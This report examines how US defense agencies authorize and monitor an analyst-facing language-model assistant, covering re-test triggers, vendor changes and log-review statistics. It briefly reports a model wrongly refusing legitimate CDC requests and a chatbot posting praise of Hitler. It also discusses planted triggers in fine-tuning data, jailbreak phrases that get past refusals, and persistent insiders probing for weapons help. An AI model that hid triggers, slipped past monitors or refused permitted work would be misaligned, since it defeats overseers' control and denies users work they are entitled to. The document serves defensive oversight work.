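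A second agency that wants the assistant for its own analysts could reuse the scans of the server program, the hashes and the report of the attempted break-in, but it would have to reassess anything specific to its own setup, such as its document library, user permissions and network connections. The AI guide also calls for reviewing whether the earlier evidence fits the new use. An official can accept that the first agency's scans were accurate and still refuse to approve the assistant for a different mission.

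For cloud services, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the military's network infrastructure, does part of the security assessment so that each customer doesn't have to repeat it. DISA assesses a provider and issues a *provisional authorization* at one of the Impact Levels. The customer's own authorizing official then approves the system that the customer runs on the provider's services. By 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir each had a provisional authorization at Level 6, the level for secret information. These authorizations cover specific services, so a buyer should check that they include the service that runs the model, as well as the storage and servers it uses.

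### A new process and unfinished AI controls

The department is replacing the Risk Management Framework. *Department of War Announces New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* (2025) criticized the framework for relying on static checklists and manual work, and introduced a five-phase process. In DoD's chart *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, the design phase covers the old steps of preparation, categorization and control selection. The build, test, onboard and operations phases correspond to implementation, assessment, authorization and monitoring, respectively. The main change is more automation. Dashboards show risks as they arise, and a watch officer can disconnect a system.

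The transition is incomplete. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, the announcement came with a two-page outline and a graphic, and a government shutdown delayed the implementation plan. The department's February manual on cyber testing still requires authorization under the old framework (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). In mid-2026 the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said an overhaul of the framework and the ATO process was under way (GovCIO Media, *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*). A program starting now should expect to produce much the same evidence as before, probably in a machine-readable format.

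Continuous monitoring will help most with faults that leave a technical trace, such as an unpatched server or an unusual login. A security dashboard would not show that the assistant had started omitting caveats from its summaries unless the agency added a measure for that.

NIST is writing *overlays*, which adapt the controls in its catalog to particular kinds of AI. In January 2026, it planned to publish the first drafts by the end of June and finish the series in 2027 (NIST, 2026). In October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still contained only an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures. NIST has not yet published the volume on adapting and using generative AI, which would fit the assistant best.

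The controls outlined so far include analyzing the effects of a change before making it, preventing data from leaving the system, filtering outputs and tracking where components came from. NIST assumes that users already have the controls for a moderate-impact system in place, so the agency would need to add its own controls for a library rated high. The overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so even the finished series is unlikely to specify how accurate a summary must be.

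### The intelligence community's rules

Intelligence agencies have an AI policy but no published passing score for AI systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires each agency to have a process for deciding whether a given AI system suits a given use. This process comes closer to judging the assistant's answers than an ATO does. The directive also provides for a central registry of models and a common framework for managing risk. When necessary, the agency's chief AI officer takes part in the authorization process. An agency can waive minimum risk practices if it reports the waiver within three days.

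The directive exempts free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as the public. The assistant would not be exempt, because a contractor changed it for the agency. Congress also requires the community's policies to cover outside models that an agency will modify, according to the legal summary site PolicyRisk. *AI Ethics*, a page on the community's website, lists interim guidance on acquiring and using foundation models, the general-purpose models on which products like the assistant are built.

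Under the directive, red teams need approval from the agency's chief AI officer before they use malicious techniques against the assistant. If the assistant could reveal the classified reports in its training data, its outputs must by default carry the highest classification of any material it has been given. A summary of a newspaper article might then be marked secret, although classification guidance can permit a lower marking.

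### What the approval leaves out

In cybersecurity, integrity means that nobody has tampered with the information. The assistant can read an unaltered report and attribute one country's submarine to another, giving the analyst a false statement without any loss of integrity in this sense. It can also give poor advice while all the documents stay secret and the servers run without interruption.

The process takes some account of performance. The department's AI guide tells teams to include model test results in the evidence for authorization. The September software instruction requires components to set measurable benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, check them before deployment and monitor them afterwards. Those requirements are in a section about using AI to develop software, so they may not cover other uses, although the phrase "each AI-enabled capability" is broad. Neither document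 sets a minimum score, so an authorizing official could approve the assistant without breaking either rule even if the complete package showed serious errors in a tenth of its summaries.

Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil took from February to the end of August 2026, though in June an OpenAI official had expected it to launch in early July. A former defense official who had taken part in tests for such approvals told Defense One that the process is "arduous". Staff have to find computing capacity, keep track of users' security conditions, gather the data that the model will use and anticipate users' requests. While DISA builds the environment, the NSA looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out.

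In this description, only the search for ways out clearly concerns the model's own behavior. The published accounts contain no results for false statements, refusals or resistance to hidden instructions. Officials may have tested all of these, but an outside buyer cannot infer that from the months of security work or the resulting Impact Level 5 accreditation.

Navy guidance also bars users from entering personally identifiable or health information, as Military Times reported, even though the portal can hold other controlled information. The same article describes the department's main example of the portal's value, in which nine Army writers produced a complete exercise order in six weeks. A much larger staff would usually need six to nine months. This is impressive evidence of speed, but the article gives no measure of the order's quality.

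The department said it added Grok to the portal to avoid dependence on one vendor and to broaden the choice of American AI. It did not cite a test result as a reason. Grok's fitness was already in dispute. In July 2025, days before the department announced its contract with xAI, the chatbot's public account on X praised Hitler. Senator Warren wrote to Hegseth that September to question the contract. xAI blamed the posts on a faulty update to the software around the model, not on the model itself. If that is correct, a government version with different software might not have the same fault, but a small change outside the weights can also make an acceptable system unacceptable. Officials should therefore authorize a specific configuration rather than a product name.

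### Weapons and legal reviews

An ATO does not authorize anyone to use a system in a weapon. The AI guide refers weapons programs to Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version of the directive defines an *autonomous* weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A *semi-autonomous* one engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may help find and rank them. Both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include systems that defend a ship or base from incoming missiles under human supervision.

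Separately, military lawyers must review a new weapon for compliance with the law of war. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires Britain to conduct these reviews. The United States never ratified the protocol but conducts them under its own policy.

Whether these rules apply to a language model depends on what people connect it to and how they use its output. The analysts' assistant summarizes documents and has no link to a weapon, so it needs neither approval. If engineers built the same model into a drone to suggest targets for an operator to choose from, it would become part of a semi-autonomous weapon system. If the drone instead attacked whatever targets the model chose, the system would be autonomous and the senior review would normally apply.

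Software that recommends targets to a headquarters is harder to classify. The department says Agent Network, for example, only presents options to commanders. If it is not part of a weapon system, the directive's approvals do not seem to apply, even when a commander accepts its suggestions within seconds. Commanders still have to obey the law of war, but that duty does not ensure that anyone tests the software beforehand. The agency can keep the assistant from gradually taking on this role by writing a ban on targeting use into the conditions of the ATO and requiring a lawyer's review before anyone lifts the ban.

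### An assurance case for the assistant

An *assurance case* is a written argument linking claims about a system's safety to the evidence for them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposed using such cases throughout the Defense Department. Several of its authors worked in the department's AI office. The overall claim in each case is that the system, used within its stated scope, will do its job without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in service. Developers split this into narrower claims, collect evidence for each, and keep the case current after fielding.

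Their main argument is that separate offices can each approve a system while all of them miss the same fault. For example, a safety board finds a robot's mechanical parts reliable, and security testers find no flaw in its software, but neither group checks whether a misleading pattern in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously. Reviews of the assistant can have similar gaps, since an expert in network security and an expert in intelligence reports may each assume that the other has examined the filters.

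The framework does not specify how much risk is acceptable, and developers write the criteria by which others judge the system. The agency should therefore set its limits before it sees any results. The following case, whose details are invented, supports limited use of the assistant (stage 4 of the fielding plan).

| Claim | Evidence | Weakest link | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only authorized users can reach the classified material, and the installed version is the one that was tested | Control assessment, attempted break-in, matching hashes, change record | No government observer watched the fine-tuning | Someone planted a trigger in the model |
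| The assistant refuses to help make chemical and biological weapons | One failure in 628 varied requests, with specialists reading every answer | Testers had 60 days, but an insider could keep trying for longer | A persistent user gets help |
| Analysts who use it for routine summaries write reports as accurate as before | Reports in stage 2 met the agreed limit. Analysts caught 172 of 200 planted errors | Planted errors may be easier to notice than the model's own | Some false statements reach finished reports |

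The evidence for refusals supports a failure rate below the agency's 1 percent limit. But that limit applies to a single request. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that a user would succeed at least once in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the system locked the account after three refused requests about chemical or biological weapons, an insider's chance of success would be about 3 percent. These figures are rough because they treat attempts as independent, when a user actually learns from each refusal. Even so, limiting attempts would reduce the risk far more than the weekly review of logs in the change record, because an insider could make hundreds of attempts between reviews. The lock should count only requests about these weapons, or analysts would lose access when the assistant wrongly refused to discuss other topics, such as a bombing.

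To test the accuracy claim, the agency gave 40 analysts five planted errors each, and they caught 86 percent. With a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same analyst, the 200 errors provide about as much information as 143 independent ones, and the lower confidence limit is about 81 percent. If 4 percent of the assistant's statements are wrong, between six and eight false statements per 1,000 would reach finished reports. The number could be higher if the assistant's own mistakes are more plausible than the planted ones.

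The possible trigger is the weakest point in the case. Testing gives numerical estimates for the other two risks, but the agency has no comparable estimate of the chance that someone planted malicious examples among 40,000 classified reports. Matching hashes show only that nobody has changed the model since the contractor delivered it. The case therefore does not yet support use beyond a small group whose work colleagues check.

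The official could attach these conditions:

1. The authorization lasts six months, applies only to the recorded version, prompt and filters, and ends early if an agreed re-test trigger occurs.
2. Twenty named analysts may use the assistant for routine summaries. Nobody may use it to choose targets.
3. A colleague checks every summary against its sources.
4. Three refused requests about chemical or biological weapons lock the account until a security officer has reviewed them.
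5. Before the first day of use, the agency completes the list of people who can add documents to the library.
6. Before any wider use, specialists with access to the weights and the training reports search both for planted triggers.
7. The head of the analysts' division signs for the risk of inaccurate reports, and the agency's chief AI officer signs for the refusals.

The last condition addresses the gap in responsibility: the authorizing official can accept the security risks, while people who understand the mission and the model accept the other risks.

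### Checklists, assurance cases and certification

In approval by checklist, every program answers the same questions, so an assessor can see at once if an answer is missing, and software can check many of the answers. Checklists also make reciprocity easier, because another agency already knows what each control means. They work well for familiar faults such as weak passwords and unpatched servers, but staff may aim to complete the list instead of securing the system. As Davies told the conference where she described the reforms, "Compliance does not equal security". For language models, there is also no tested list of controls that together would make their answers reliable.

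An assurance case suits a new kind of system better than a checklist does, because its writers have to explain why the evidence supports a particular use. Exam scores could satisfy a checklist item, but a reviewer of a good assurance case would ask how they are relevant to summarizing intelligence. However, each case requires skilled writers and reviewers, and the writers usually want the system approved.

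In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire. An agency could make the same mistake by assuming a system is safe because its public version is widely used. The best protection is to have someone outside the program try to refute the system's safety case before the approving official reads it.

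In independent certification, an outside body tests a product against a published standard. Buyers do not have to rely on the seller or their own program office, and one certificate can serve many buyers. Accredited outside firms already assess commercial cloud services for the US government in a similar way, usually at the provider's expense. The main obstacle for language models is the lack of a suitable standard. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages its AI work, so a certified company can still release a model that gives unreliable answers. A certificate for the public version would also lose much of its value once the contractor fine-tuned the weights.

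The agency can use each method where it works best. Certification suits parts that stay the same across many customers, such as encryption modules and cloud servers, and a checklist suits the network and user accounts. The model's answers need an assurance case, because their safety depends on what these particular analysts do with them. This adds work to an already slow process, though much of the evidence would come from tests the agency has to run anyway. For an unclassified tool that drafts travel forms, a checklist and a short trial would probably be enough.

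## Re-testing after updates and on networks the vendor cannot see

The authorization for the analysts' assistant lasts six months unless a re-test trigger ends it sooner. During that time, the air gap prevents the vendor from changing the assistant unannounced, though it creates other problems. The vendor of a public service can replace a model or adjust its filters overnight without telling customers, but the assistant's weights stay as the agency tested them until someone carries in a new file.

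However, fixes take longer to arrive. Suppose someone publishes a phrase that gets past the public version's refusals. The vendor notices it in its traffic and blocks it within a day, but the agency runs its own filters, so this does not protect it. Agency staff have to hear of the phrase, try it on the assistant, write and test a new rule, and carry the rule across the air gap. This could take weeks, and an analyst could read about the phrase at home the evening it is published.

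The customer also has to watch for misuse and wrong answers, because the vendor never sees the analysts' questions.

### What vendors can see and control

The most detailed public account of what a vendor can see and do inside classified systems comes from Anthropic's lawsuits over its removal from them. In an April brief, Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in Washington that it could influence Claude only before the military deployed it. After that, the company said, it had no access to the model, could not see how people used it, and could not operate any filter or monitor.

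*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) treats these facts as undisputed. It adds that Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but that Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The commercial version's safeguards can intervene while a user is working, so a buyer would have been wrong to assume that the two versions had the same filters.

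The government originally argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. A memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael also warned of "drift", meaning Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The court found nothing in the record to explain how either could happen, since a deployed model is static. By August the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door. It conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, but argued that it could not trust the company.

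At a hearing in May, government lawyer Sharon Swingle said the software might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of". Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas said the department would need a new model within three months and that it would be totally different, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. His majority opinion in September, which Bot Mutiny quoted, held that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot use systems "trapped in amber".

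Anthropic and Katsas can both be right, because the vendor cannot change the model between updates but decides what the new weights contain at each update. The California court pointed out that the department can test every new version, and that the record contained no explanation of why such tests would miss drift or hidden bias. This is a good answer to concerns about ordinary loss of quality, but a weaker one to Swingle's concern, because testers may need access to the weights to find a hidden restriction.

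OpenAI has nearly the opposite arrangement in its classified cloud, where it runs the filters itself. It says this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. But a filter update could block a request that used to work, perhaps during an operation. The government objected to Anthropic's supposed power to change a system in use, yet OpenAI has that power over its filters, by its own account. In that account, OpenAI does not say whether the department approves each update or hears of it beforehand. A customer should require notice of every filter change, because otherwise it cannot tell when its test results stopped applying.

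### A monitoring routine

For the assistant, the agency could set up the following routine before the first day of use:

1. **Check the files.** Each time the server starts, it compares the hashes of the weights, system prompt and filter settings with the approved ones, and stops if any differ.
2. **Run a hidden test set every week.** Testers put 500 questions from the independent test set to the assistant twice, once with a frozen copy of the document library and once with the live library.
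3. **Review the logs.** Reviewers read a random 5 percent of answers, and every answer that a filter flagged or an analyst complained about.
4. **Report incidents.** One named officer receives all reports, can suspend the assistant, and sends the contractor and vendor a version without secrets.
5. **Keep a tested earlier version ready.** Staff practice switching back to it.

Running the hidden test with both libraries helps locate a fault. If scores fall with both, the likely cause is the server program, the hardware or the filters. If they fall only with the live library, the documents are probably the cause. For agents with memory, Richard and colleagues suggest a related check in which testers keep a frozen copy of the approved system and feed it a sample of live requests to see how far the system in use has diverged from it.

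Scores also vary from run to run, so testers should repeat the set perhaps 20 times at installation to learn the normal range. Even then, if each weekly test has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 26 weeks is 74 percent. Lowering the risk to 0.2 percent per test reduces that chance to about 5 percent, but small faults then take longer to detect. If an AI judge does the grading, its version and instructions must stay fixed too. Richard and colleagues cite research in which rewording a judge's instructions changed its verdicts, even though the meaning was the same.

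A fixed test set becomes less useful with age. Analysts may file reports that contain the answers, and the search program can then find them. The model's knowledge also becomes outdated, and testers cannot detect this with old questions and old answers. They should add some questions from recent work every month and score those separately.

The incident channel matters because a vendor can fix only the faults it knows about. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude was refusing some of its requests because the agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem once it became aware of it. On an air-gapped network, someone has to take a report of the fault off the network before the vendor can act on it.

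Staff can safely send a fault report out of the classified network if they first reproduce the fault on the unclassified twin, using invented names and open documents. The vendor then gets the version's hash, the number of times the fault occurred, and a working example that contains no secrets. A classification officer still has to review the report. If the fault does not appear on the twin, it may come from the classified training reports or the library, and the contractor's cleared staff have to look for it. Unclassified warnings can enter the network much more easily. The contract should require the vendor to tell the agency about serious faults in the public version, because millions of public users will probably find them first.

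To switch back to an earlier version, the agency needs the old weights, prompt, filters and server program, and test results for that exact combination. Restoring the old server program can bring back a security flaw that a patch had fixed. Running the old weights on the patched program creates an untested system, so staff should test that pairing in advance. The first version has no predecessor, so the fallback is to work without the assistant, and analysts need enough unaided practice to do that. Agents with memory are harder to restore because, as Richard and colleagues note, returning to a saved state discards what the system has stored since.

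### How long log review takes to find a fault

Suppose that the 20 analysts in limited use each get 20 answers a day, or 400 in total. If a share r of those answers goes to reviewers and a fault affects a share f of all answers, the number of working days until reviewers have a 95 percent chance of having read at least one faulty answer is about

days = 3 / (400 × r × f)

The 3 comes from the same calculation as the upper limit for a test with no failures. The table assumes that the fault occurs at random and that reviewers recognize it when they see it.

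| Share of answers reviewed | Answers read per day | Fault in 1 of 100 | Fault in 1 of 1,000 | Fault in 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 75 days | 750 days | 7,500 days |
| 5% | 20 | 15 days | 150 days | 1,500 days |
| 20% | 80 | 4 days | 38 days | 375 days |
| 100% | 400 | 1 day | 8 days | 75 days |

At a 5 percent review rate, a fault that affects one answer in 1,000 could easily go undetected for the whole six-month authorization, which contains about 125 working days. Analysts caught 86 percent of the planted errors in the agency's test. If reviewers recognize faults at the same rate, all the detection times grow by about a sixth.

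Analysts receive about 3/r faulty answers before this point, however often the fault occurs. At a review rate of 5 percent, that is 60 faulty answers, a figure officials may find easier to judge than the review rate itself. They may be able to tolerate 60 clumsy summaries but could not tolerate 60 sets of instructions for making a nerve agent, so random sampling cannot be the main protection against rare and serious faults.

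Reviewers find faults much faster if they check suspicious answers first. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 answers, and the filters flag 2 percent of answers, or eight a day, including half of the faulty ones. About one flagged answer in 40 is then faulty, and reviewers who read all eight each day have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fault in about 15 days, a tenth of the time random review takes. They still need the random sample, because the overall fault rate cannot be estimated from flagged answers alone and some faults never trigger a flag.

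During limited use, a colleague already checks every summary against its sources, so the bottom row of the table applies to factual errors. Reviewers read the logs to find problems that a finished summary doesn't show, such as an important report that the search program failed to retrieve. If the agency later expands to 200 analysts, a 5 percent sample will be 200 answers a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes almost 17 hours, a full working day for two people.

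### Re-test triggers for each layer

Before installation, an agency should specify what triggers a re-test for each layer of the change record and which test to run. If it waits until after each change to decide, it will be tempted to conclude that little re-testing is necessary. The sizes below come from the calculations for the assistant's first tests. "Weapons requests" are the 628 requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, of which at most two may succeed.

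| Layer | Trigger | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | New release or new vendor | All model tests, then the fielding stages |
| Fine-tuning | Any further training, even on the same reports | 1,550 ability questions, 1,200 other harmful requests, all weapons requests, a shortened user trial |
| Precision | New bit count or compression settings | 770 ability questions, 1,200 other harmful requests, all weapons requests |
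| Refusal policy | Any change to the written list or the way the contractor enforces it | 1,200 other harmful requests, all weapons requests, a set of legitimate military questions |
| System prompt | Any edit | The 500 hidden questions. All weapons requests if the edit concerns the assistant's role or limits |
| Filters and monitoring | New version, category or blocking score | All weapons requests by the analysts' route, and 500 ordinary requests to count mistaken blocks |
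| Retrieval | New search settings, a new kind of source, or 10 percent more documents | The hidden questions with the live library, and planted documents with false or hostile text |
| Tools and permissions | Any new tool or right to change data | Return to stage 2 of the fielding plan |
| Serving software | Patch, new program or different chips | The hidden questions, compared one by one with the last run |

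Some evidence expires even when no file has changed. Analysts may check less carefully as they get used to the assistant, so the agency should repeat the planted-error test every three months. A new task or a new group of users also invalidates the user trial. Richard and colleagues mention renewed approval triggered by behavior, an idea borrowed from aviation and nuclear power. A confirmed alarm in the weekly test or one successful weapons request in real use could suspend the assistant's authorization until someone finds the cause.

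### Patches, new versions and new vendors

A *patch* changes the software around the model and leaves the hash of the weights the same. The agency can usually test one in a day, which matters because delaying a security patch is also risky. The weights themselves cannot be patched. The California court's order explains that developers cannot update Claude like ordinary software and have to train a new model to replace the old one. If the contractor trains a small add-on to fix one fault and merges it into the assistant, the weights change, and the fine-tuning trigger applies even if the contractor calls it a patch.

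If the agency moves to a new version from the same vendor, the contractor must repeat the fine-tuning, refusal training and compression on the new weights. The agency can reuse its questions, test software and library, but not its earlier results. It can compare the new version with the old one in paired tests to see whether analysts would gain or lose by the change. Specialists need about 31 hours to read the 628 answers to the weapons requests, at three minutes each. The fielding stages take much longer, since parallel running and limited use alone last 12 weeks. A vendor that releases a model every three months would have its next one ready before the trial ended. The agency should skip a new version unless it repairs a fault or adds something analysts need.

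When the agency changes vendors, instructions written for the old model may work badly on the new one, and tool requests may have a different format. The license, the incident contacts and the vendor's access to the system also change, as do the model's typical mistakes. Analysts who have learned that one model drops caveats may not notice that its replacement invents dates, so the 86 percent catch rate does not apply to the new model. The agency therefore has to repeat the full user trial, including the planted errors, which should now imitate the new model's mistakes.

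### The 2026 change of vendors

After the dispute over contract terms, the department had to replace models on its classified networks within months. Moving Maven Smart System from Claude to other vendors' models required new tests of ability, refusals and resistance to hidden instructions. Staff also had to check every prompt written for Claude and every connection through which a model requests data. A new trial with analysts was needed because they were now judging a different model's answers.

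The court order gives some idea of how the department usually tests models. Before each new Claude model went into use, cloud companies and the department tested its security and ran their own evaluations. They gave the model prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with earlier baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. If the replacements went through the same process, the department has compared them directly with Claude.

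Michael told Vincent and other reporters how much of the work had moved and which models users liked. The department has not disclosed which tests it ran on the models that replaced Claude in Maven, whether they did worse than Claude on any task, or whether analysts used the old and new models side by side. It is also not publicly known whether independent operational testers took part or whether faults appeared after the change. The department may have tested thoroughly in secret, but outsiders cannot tell. Users' preference for a newer or faster model is not evidence that its answers are more accurate.

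The order to remove Claude from all systems also took away the usual fallback, because staff could not return to a product they had to delete. Michael's plan to keep several models available would help, provided that each has current test results. If three vendors each release a new version every three months and the department adopts them all, every important use would need 12 full re-tests a year.

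### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators face a similar problem with AI that developers keep improving. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets the maker instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* for approval. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI devices, the plan should describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without another submission as long as it follows the plan. Other significant changes still need the ordinary review.

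Nuclear regulation uses a screening rule instead of a list. An American nuclear plant operator can make some changes without prior approval if a written evaluation shows that they raise neither the risk nor the consequences of an accident more than minimally. Richard and colleagues include both change plans and screening rules among the possible ways to renew approval of military AI agents.

The FDA's approach fits part of the defense problem. It would let the authorizing official settle the tests and limits before seeing any results, and would save weeks on small changes. But an FDA plan covers specific changes to a product with a stated medical purpose, such as retraining software that finds strokes on brain scans. A new version of a general-purpose model can change thousands of behaviors that nobody listed beforehand. The FDA is also independent of the manufacturer and the hospital, while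 the Defense Department buys, approves and uses its own systems. And a device maker can often collect results from hospitals, while the assistant's vendor cannot collect them from an air-gapped network.

The official could reasonably pre-approve some changes to the assistant: server patches, stricter filter settings, corrections to the system prompt and routine additions to the library. Each change would have to pass the test in the trigger table, with the previous version kept ready for use. New weights, looser refusals, new tools and new vendors would still need a fresh decision, though the tests for them could also be written in advance.

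The plan should compare every update with the version the official approved. If testers compare each update only with the one before it, small losses can add up unnoticed. With enough test questions, six updates that each lower accuracy by 0.8 points could all pass a test that allows a one-point drop, leaving the assistant 4.8 points less accurate than the approved version.
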